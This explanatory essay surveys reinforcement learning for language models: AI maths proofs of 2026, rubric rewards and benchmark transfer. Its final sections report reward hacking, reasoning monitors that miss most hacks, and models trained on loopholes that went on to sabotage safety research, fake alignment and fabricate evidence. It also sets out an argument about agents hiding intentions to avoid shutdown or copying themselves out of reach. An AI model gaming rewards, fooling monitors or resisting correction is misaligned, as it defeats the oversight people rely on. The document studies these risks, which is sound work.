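Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that, however many numbers a set has, its largest could be smaller than the largest in the matching set of powers of two by at most some fixed factor. Astra proved that there is no such limit. Astra also proved the opposite of what Erdős and two colleagues had suspected about problem 74.

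Problem 548 shows how hard it is to judge novelty. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós made the conjecture in 1962. Astra's proof goes through all n! orderings of the points and counts the edges at whichever point comes first. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge has two ends and the other points can follow in any order. An inductive argument shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if some tree with k points is missing. Therefore

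2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

and a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique in combinatorics, yet mathematicians had missed this use of it for 64 years.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that OpenAI published many of the solutions in a single release. Two months after the test began, its first scores were already a poor guide to what the best unreleased model could do.

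### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for deciding whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and speeds up as it shrinks, and the shrinking keeps its energy finite. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official formulation allows, and doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without one.

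People made several of the important decisions. OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Staff gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents. Some groups looked for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a breakdown. About 100 agents then solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, including the group that succeeded.

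That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the start. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Like a tree search, the effort pursued many lines and moved resources to the promising ones, but staff did much of the steering that a value function does in AlphaZero.

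NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from it so far. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, said everyone had expected this prize problem to be the next one solved. OpenAI began its effort because of rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI denies seeing their work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

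### 722 manuscripts and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious.

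Specialists have only begun to work through the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a November survey, reports general agreement that the results range from Fields Medal level to wrong. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, far less than Navier–Stokes took. OpenAI said its model had also failed on thousands of problems, but it did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell what kind of problem the model fails on.

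In November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean said they had "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It would fill about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge published no readable account. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia) reports that he said he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude had made rapid progress near the end. The proof is stronger evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what a model can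 do alone.

### How much credit does the training deserve?

Developers have said little about how they trained these models. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes result gives the number of agents, messages and tokens, but not the training method. Developers have said more about the 2025 olympiad systems. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time. Google's description, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, mentions reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data. The 2026 models presumably had similar training on a larger scale, but nobody has published a comparison of one of them with the same model before reinforcement learning.

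The Erdős results give some indirect evidence that training matters. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, while four other models each failed their single attempt with a $300 budget. One attempt per model is a small sample, but Astra's consistency suggests that it had a reliable approach to the problem. That approach probably came from some mixture of a larger network, better pretraining text and more reinforcement learning.

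Very large searches make it harder to assign credit. If a crucial idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up in each attempt, it has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI's agents shared their work, so their attempts were not independent, and trying an idea is only the start of a proof. Still, enough attempts can uncover an idea that training never made likely, provided that there is a way to recognise a success. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't determine which half-finished approach to pursue.

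Once trained, AlphaGo Zero played every game of Go at a superhuman level, taking a few seconds a move. The 2026 models solve some problems and fail on many others, and their hardest successes took either thousands of agents or months of earlier human work. Their advantage over AlphaZero is that the same model can work on fluids, graphs and prime numbers.

### Discovery or recombination?

The case for discovery is stronger than correct proofs alone would make it, because several results contradict what experts believed and some have been useful to others. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on the unit distance result, including one by Bloom and three colleagues that disproves another well-known conjecture for real numbers. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark because many were obscure and were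 solved by simple changes to known techniques. He now calls the solutions to the unit distance problem and two others a "watershed moment".

The case that models recombine existing ideas is strongest where human work was already close to the result. One of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August constructs a non-sofic group, an object whose existence had been a central open question in group theory. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician, told Scientific American that two earlier papers showed that people were not stuck on the problem, and that OpenAI seemed to ignore them in its first press release. A Lean certificate can't settle such a dispute, because it establishes that a proof is correct but not where its ideas came from. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found solutions already in the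 literature.

Recombining known techniques can still produce a discovery, though. Move 37 was a standard type of move in an unusual place, and much of human mathematics also consists of known techniques in new places. The results of 2026 clearly meet the first two conditions for a counterpart of move 37, since many are new and Lean has checked them. Whether they meet the third remains open. AlphaGo's developers knew the probability that its human-trained network gave the move, but no one has published an equivalent figure for the decisive step in any of these proofs.

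AlphaGo also never had to decide which questions were worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Some mathematicians think that some questions in OpenAI's October release were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for the company's staff to have thought of, and suspect that the model chose them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

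## Does it work where no program can check the answer?

No program can check whether someone has chosen a question worth asking, and much professional work is more like choosing such a question than like proving a theorem. The rules of Go fix one goal, both players agree on who won, and the result arrives within a few hundred moves. With a company's strategy or a financial plan, the goal may be vague, competent people may disagree about whether the work met it, and the outcome may take years to appear. Luck also affects the outcome. A client can lose money on sound advice, and an adviser can't average out the luck by rerunning the decade a million times, as a poker program can by replaying hands.

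Experts disagree even about work they have in front of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. A model trained on either committee's decisions would partly learn that committee's taste.

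### Turning judgment into a checklist

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model judge each answer against a rubric, and used the score as the reward in GRPO. In its simplest form the reward is

r = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) / (total weight of all the criteria)

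If the only criterion is that the answer matches the answer key, this is the ordinary reward of 0 or 1.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is severely acidic. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. Using the right formula and recommending the safe dose are "essential" and weigh 1.0 each. Three "important" criteria weigh 0.7 each. An optional criterion weighs 0.3 and a warning about overcorrection weighs 0.9, for a total of 5.3.

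Fixed weights can rank answers badly. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommends the full 780 units meets two criteria and scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. An answer that recommends 150 units and explains nothing scores 1.0/5.3, or 0.19, so training would favour the riskier advice. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

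They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives scores on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical advice against criteria written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's score out of ten | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
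| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and combining them added roughly 4 points. What looks like the same recipe scored 37.2% in another experiment, so differences of about a point mean little.

GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The science results help check this, because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with an answer key. On that test, rubrics beat plain judge scores by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

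A rubric also can't reward an idea that its writer didn't foresee, and Silver and Sutton make the same objection to human ratings. A Go professional writing a rubric in 2015 would probably have marked down a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and a policy trained on that rubric would have learned to avoid AlphaGo's move 37.

Later work uses rubrics alongside checkers as well as in place of them. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, one project combined exact rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones and did better than with either alone. Another used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a matcher would let through. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, with guidance from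 subject experts. A dense reward gives feedback more often than once at the end.

Developers can also train the judge. Gunjal and colleagues cite a project in which a single trained reward model scored answers in medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics without adjustments for each subject. But a trained judge can still accept wrong answers and is open to reward hacking.

### Six days on someone else's research question

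Another approach keeps the exact checker but makes the task longer. The developer gives an agent a simulated computer with files and software and a job that may take hours, then has a program check the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests like this. In one, agents enter 75 data-science competitions. In another, they train small language models, which are scored on question answering. A developer could use such scores as rewards. The method works only if a program can measure success by a metric chosen in advance.

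To see what happens without such a metric, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers.

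The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistics, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on the same question, although it found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial ones.

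Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team planned to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

The agents could consult AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts did. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could bring quick progress if it had a reliable judge of research quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) likewise aims to exploit the gap between producing good work and recognising it.

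It is unclear whether such a judge exists yet. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. That reviewer would also give every paper in a GRPO group the same reward, so each paper's advantage would be zero. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to write more drafts like them.

Training on such tasks would also be expensive. At $3,000 an attempt, one group of eight attempts would cost up to $24,000 and produce eight rewards, while R1-Zero's rewards cost about 4 cents each. The $3,000 figure uses commercial prices and the 4-cent figure includes only rented processors, but most of the difference comes from the length of the task.

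### Does mathematics make a model better at anything else?

If developers can't reward good judgment directly, they might still get some of it by training models on mathematics and code. In SPIRAL, what a model learned from playing poker transferred to mathematics, but a program can check both tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that do well at mathematics and found that most models' gains had not transferred to other subjects. Gains transferred more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on worked solutions. To isolate the cause, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by GRPO with a reward for the right answer.

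| Test | Base model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Training with GRPO on mathematics alone raised scores by 18.2 points on questions in conversation, 15.1 in science and 10.9 in programming, but only 2.6 in medicine and 0.8 in following instructions. Resemblance to mathematics doesn't explain this pattern, since scores rose more on the conversation test than in science. R1-Zero was also weaker than the finished R1 at following instructions.

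Part of the rise may come from the base model learning to present an answer properly, as in the experiments with a single training problem. All of these tests have known answers or rules for grading, so they show transfer between checkable subjects but not whether training on mathematics helps with an essay, a strategy or a choice of research direction. Kirgis and colleagues' agents are some evidence that it doesn't help enough, since their engineering was far ahead of their judgment. But nobody ran the same agents without reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what that training contributed.

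### One network, many unfamiliar games

AlphaZero needed a new network and a new training run for each game. Language models now handle a wider range of tasks, and even a wider range of games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. In tests before the launch, people could solve all of them.

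In the spring of 2026 the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

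The score depends heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI had complained that the standard test understated GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

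ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures presumably come from the more generous harness, so Astra's 99.9% is a better comparison than its 62.7%.

With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used that notation to plan its moves. MuZero's Atari agents also planned with a learned model, but only after billions of frames of practice. Astra's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so everything it learns about a new game is in its notes and reasoning.

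This breadth is limited because the games are deterministic, their designers set the goals, and a program checks whether the player has reached them. ARC Prize stresses that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

### Where the breadth comes from

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning on one game doesn't produce breadth by itself, so pretraining on text is the obvious source. Huan and colleagues' measurements support this. Training on mathematics problems shifted the model's internal representations of them by 8.5 with GRPO and by 19.2 with imitation. On mathematics, the words whose use GRPO changed most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So". GRPO seems to have changed how the model works through a problem and left most of its knowledge in place, which fits Yao's view that the prior deserves more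 credit than the algorithm.

But the ability doesn't come entirely from pretraining. As of March 2026, base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles on which the best reasoning models now score 98.5%. GPT-5.5 was also trained on an enormous amount of text, but it scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

Most plausibly, pretraining lets a model respond to almost any situation, and reinforcement learning teaches it to keep testing and correcting its responses over a long task. The evidence for the role of reinforcement learning is weaker, because the models that improved so fast during 2026 also differed in size, training text and memory management. A clean test would run one of these models on the same games at each stage of its training, starting with the base model.

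## What would a return of game-style learning change for AI safety?

AlphaZero's developers didn't have to worry about how it pursued a win. The rules defined winning exactly, and the system could only move pieces on a simulated board. An agent that learns by trial and error in the open world has neither protection. Its reward is only a proxy for what people want, as the points were in CoastRunners, and the agent can act on whatever produces the reward, including the people who provide it.

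### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton propose to handle this by letting the reward change. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. In what they call a bi-level optimisation, the upper level would adjust the network according to the user's satisfaction, and the lower level would train the agent on the resulting reward. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of learning.

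Silver and Sutton accept that some risks would grow. An agent that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits, because the agent could notice that it was causing distress and change course, and people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. Their example is a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips. People would show concern long before the end, and the reward would change. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set one another, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". (Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

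### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on alignment for reinforcement learning agents, replied the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will have more in common with MuZero than with language models, but he thinks this proposal would produce agents that cooperate only as long as cooperating benefits them.

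Byrnes starts with the reward. A step counter can record steps when no one is walking, so an agent could attach it to a paint shaker. Suppose the agent earns one point per thousand recorded steps and one per hour of sleep. It earns 15 points if the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps seven hours, but 107 if it shakes the tracker until it records 100,000 steps. If the upper level cuts the weight on steps to a tenth, the totals are 7.8 and 17, so shaking the tracker still earns more. If it drops steps from the reward, the agent can raise the sleep figure by drugging the user. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which a clever way of choosing doesn't help because every choice is bad.

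The user would object to the paint shaker, and Silver relies on that objection. Byrnes answers that the user's feedback is also a measurement, and that an agent could raise it by pressuring the user.

His second problem is that the value function an agent uses to choose between plans can be wrong in situations unlike its training. KataGo misjudged the threat to its ring of stones in much the same way. In Go, such an error loses a game and further training can correct it, but that training would come too late if the error led an agent to copy itself out of its developers' reach.

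Developers currently deal with both problems by training an agent, watching it, switching it off if it misbehaves, and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a good while. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to work around being switched off as it would any other obstacle. Hiding its intentions would then be part of a good plan.

This is a strong argument against the proposal as written. Silver and Sutton don't explain what would stop an agent from influencing the feedback, and the paperclip example assumes people can still change the reward once they are alarmed. The argument is less certain as a forecast, because it concerns agents that succeed at unfamiliar long-term plans on the first attempt, and Byrnes says nobody has yet invented the algorithms for that. His claim that every available reward is dangerous also rests on examples, though he offers to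 find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down.

One reader objected in the comments that flawed rewards might limit an agent's abilities as well. An agent that learns to write papers that look good but are wrong doesn't become a great researcher, so developers might have to solve reward hacking before they got strength like AlphaZero's outside games. Byrnes replied that an owner could press a reward button only after confirming a result, such as money arriving in the bank. Such an agent could be very profitable and still have an incentive to seize the button. He doesn't think the button would work for alignment research, where experts still persuade one another of incorrect arguments. The disagreement is about how much valuable work people can check once it is done.

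Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, so a supervisor with a veto would probably have blocked it. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that would never occur to people, while a DeepMind group working on a method called MONA considers effective strategies dangerous if people can't understand them. Byrnes thinks both are right about the facts. He finds MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI probably needs long-term goals.

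### What human text contributes

Byrnes doesn't make the same prediction about current language models, because pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. A model trained on what people write in a given situation tends to write the same thing, so it picks up their courtesy. An agent that learns only from rewards can watch a man queue for ice cream and learn how to get ice cream, but it doesn't learn to want to respect the queue. Byrnes therefore accepts a chatbot's apparent niceness as some evidence that it is nice, with caveats. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language, which he expects to make reward hacking a serious problem again.

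AlphaZero began with random parameters, so it had no human habits. A model like R1-Zero starts with them, but verifiable-reward training doesn't protect them. The checker scores the answer, so training reinforces whatever text leads to correct answers, whether or not a person would write it. A penalty for drifting from a reference copy only weakly restrains the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps during R1-Zero's training, or about 26 times. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but didn't limit how far the model could eventually go.

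Silver and Sutton would count some of this drift as progress. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. Byrnes sees a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour in models trained this way.

The drift was modest in the small training runs researchers have measured, but those results don't show what happens in much longer runs on larger models.

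### Can people still read the reasoning?

Developers use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour, often by having a second model read them. *Monitorability* is the extent to which this works. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

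R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it slightly harder to read. DeepSeek traced this to a base model pretrained on several languages, so the model was combining human languages rather than inventing one. For R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the answers slightly less accurate.

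Reasoning can also be readable and still leave out what matters. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks. They rewarded one copy of each model for doing the task as stated and another for something else. A monitor then read the instructions and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The monitor's score is 1 if it catches every hack that the flawed reward caused and raises no false alarms, and 0 if it catches none. The figures are averages over the three models.

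| Task | What the flawed reward paid for | Hack rate with the correct reward | Hack rate with the flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

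The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the first task, models reasoned mainly about keeping to the length limit, then wrote up to three times the permitted length. Nobody had trained them to hide anything. Training changed what the models produced, but they kept reasoning about the instructions they were given.

These flaws were artificial and rewarded the wrong behaviour every time, so a real checker with occasional errors may have a weaker effect. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. They had a language model compare attempts that earned different rewards and describe which behaviour it thought was being rewarded. When they added this description to the training prompts, the models wrote openly about the real reward, in one case saying "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or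 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

Other researchers have changed the training itself. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), standard reinforcement learning can raise rewards while the chain of thought under-reports shortcuts. It also reports that a different policy update makes the shortcuts more visible with the same rewards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tests a separate training stage that strengthens the statistical link between the reasoning and the output, to recover monitorability lost in earlier training.

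In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop can't be clearly attributed to outcome rewards, because Astra's architecture had also changed. Kahn reports that part of its network passes information through the same layers several times without writing any text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited this to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, which Kahn doesn't specify.

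### When cheating spreads

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to exploit flaws in the company's coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. A system prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable during training largely prevented this other misbehaviour, though the models still hacked.

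Two groups have since repeated the experiment on open models, with different degrees of success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as a way to end the program before any test ran. The models learned to hack consistently, but wider misbehaviour was uneven. In one test, the model plays an AI trading assistant that learns its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the chance to fabricate the evidence. The 7-billion-parameter model fabricated evidence in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another, but scored 10% or less on the other tests after both runs. In one setting, the largest model became less misaligned after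 training.

Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B, trained by GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose when the model began hacking, but not in runs that never learned to hack. A prompt that called hacking acceptable kept misbehaviour near the level in those runs, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model this view before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model endorsed reward hacking when asked and stood by this when challenged, but after learning to hack it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents.

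They suspect that the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with misalignment. That association presumably came from human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things. The CoastRunners agent was not trained on text, so circling the lagoon could not teach it that it was a cheat. Pretraining on human text may therefore make a model's goals more familiar to us but also let a narrow fault spread to the rest of its behavior.

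Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. When Golechha and colleagues penalized a 32-billion-parameter model for drifting from its starting point, it still learned to hack, but it more often wrote in its chain of thought that it was solving the problem. Models trained without the penalty discussed the hack openly and misbehaved more elsewhere.

### Are narrow tasks easier to supervise?

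The reader who questioned Byrnes about capabilities also pointed out that reward hacking was hardly a concern in the games where AlphaZero succeeded, and that much the same is true of mathematics. On this view, training on checkable answers keeps much of the safety of games. A prover working in Lean can choose only tactics, the kernel rejects invalid proofs, and there is no user to manipulate. Jose and Stastny's results support this, since the same training with the loopholes closed did not produce the rise in misbehaviour. Byrnes's objections apply much more strongly to an agent that manages someone's health for years.

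The reader's exception for programming, where reward hacking does happen, covers one of the main uses of verifiable-reward training. Supervising a system on a narrow task also doesn't make the system narrow. AlphaZero couldn't carry anything it learned about Go into chess, so any bad habit stayed within one game. The UK institute's models practised only on programming problems during reinforcement learning, but some of them then framed a colleague.

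Learning in the open world has one safety advantage, which is that physical experience takes time. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs lengthy trials, and that this kind of delay may slow AI self-improvement. Checkable tasks mostly lack this delay. R1-Zero finished its training in a little over eight days, and training that fast leaves people little time to notice if a model is learning the wrong thing.
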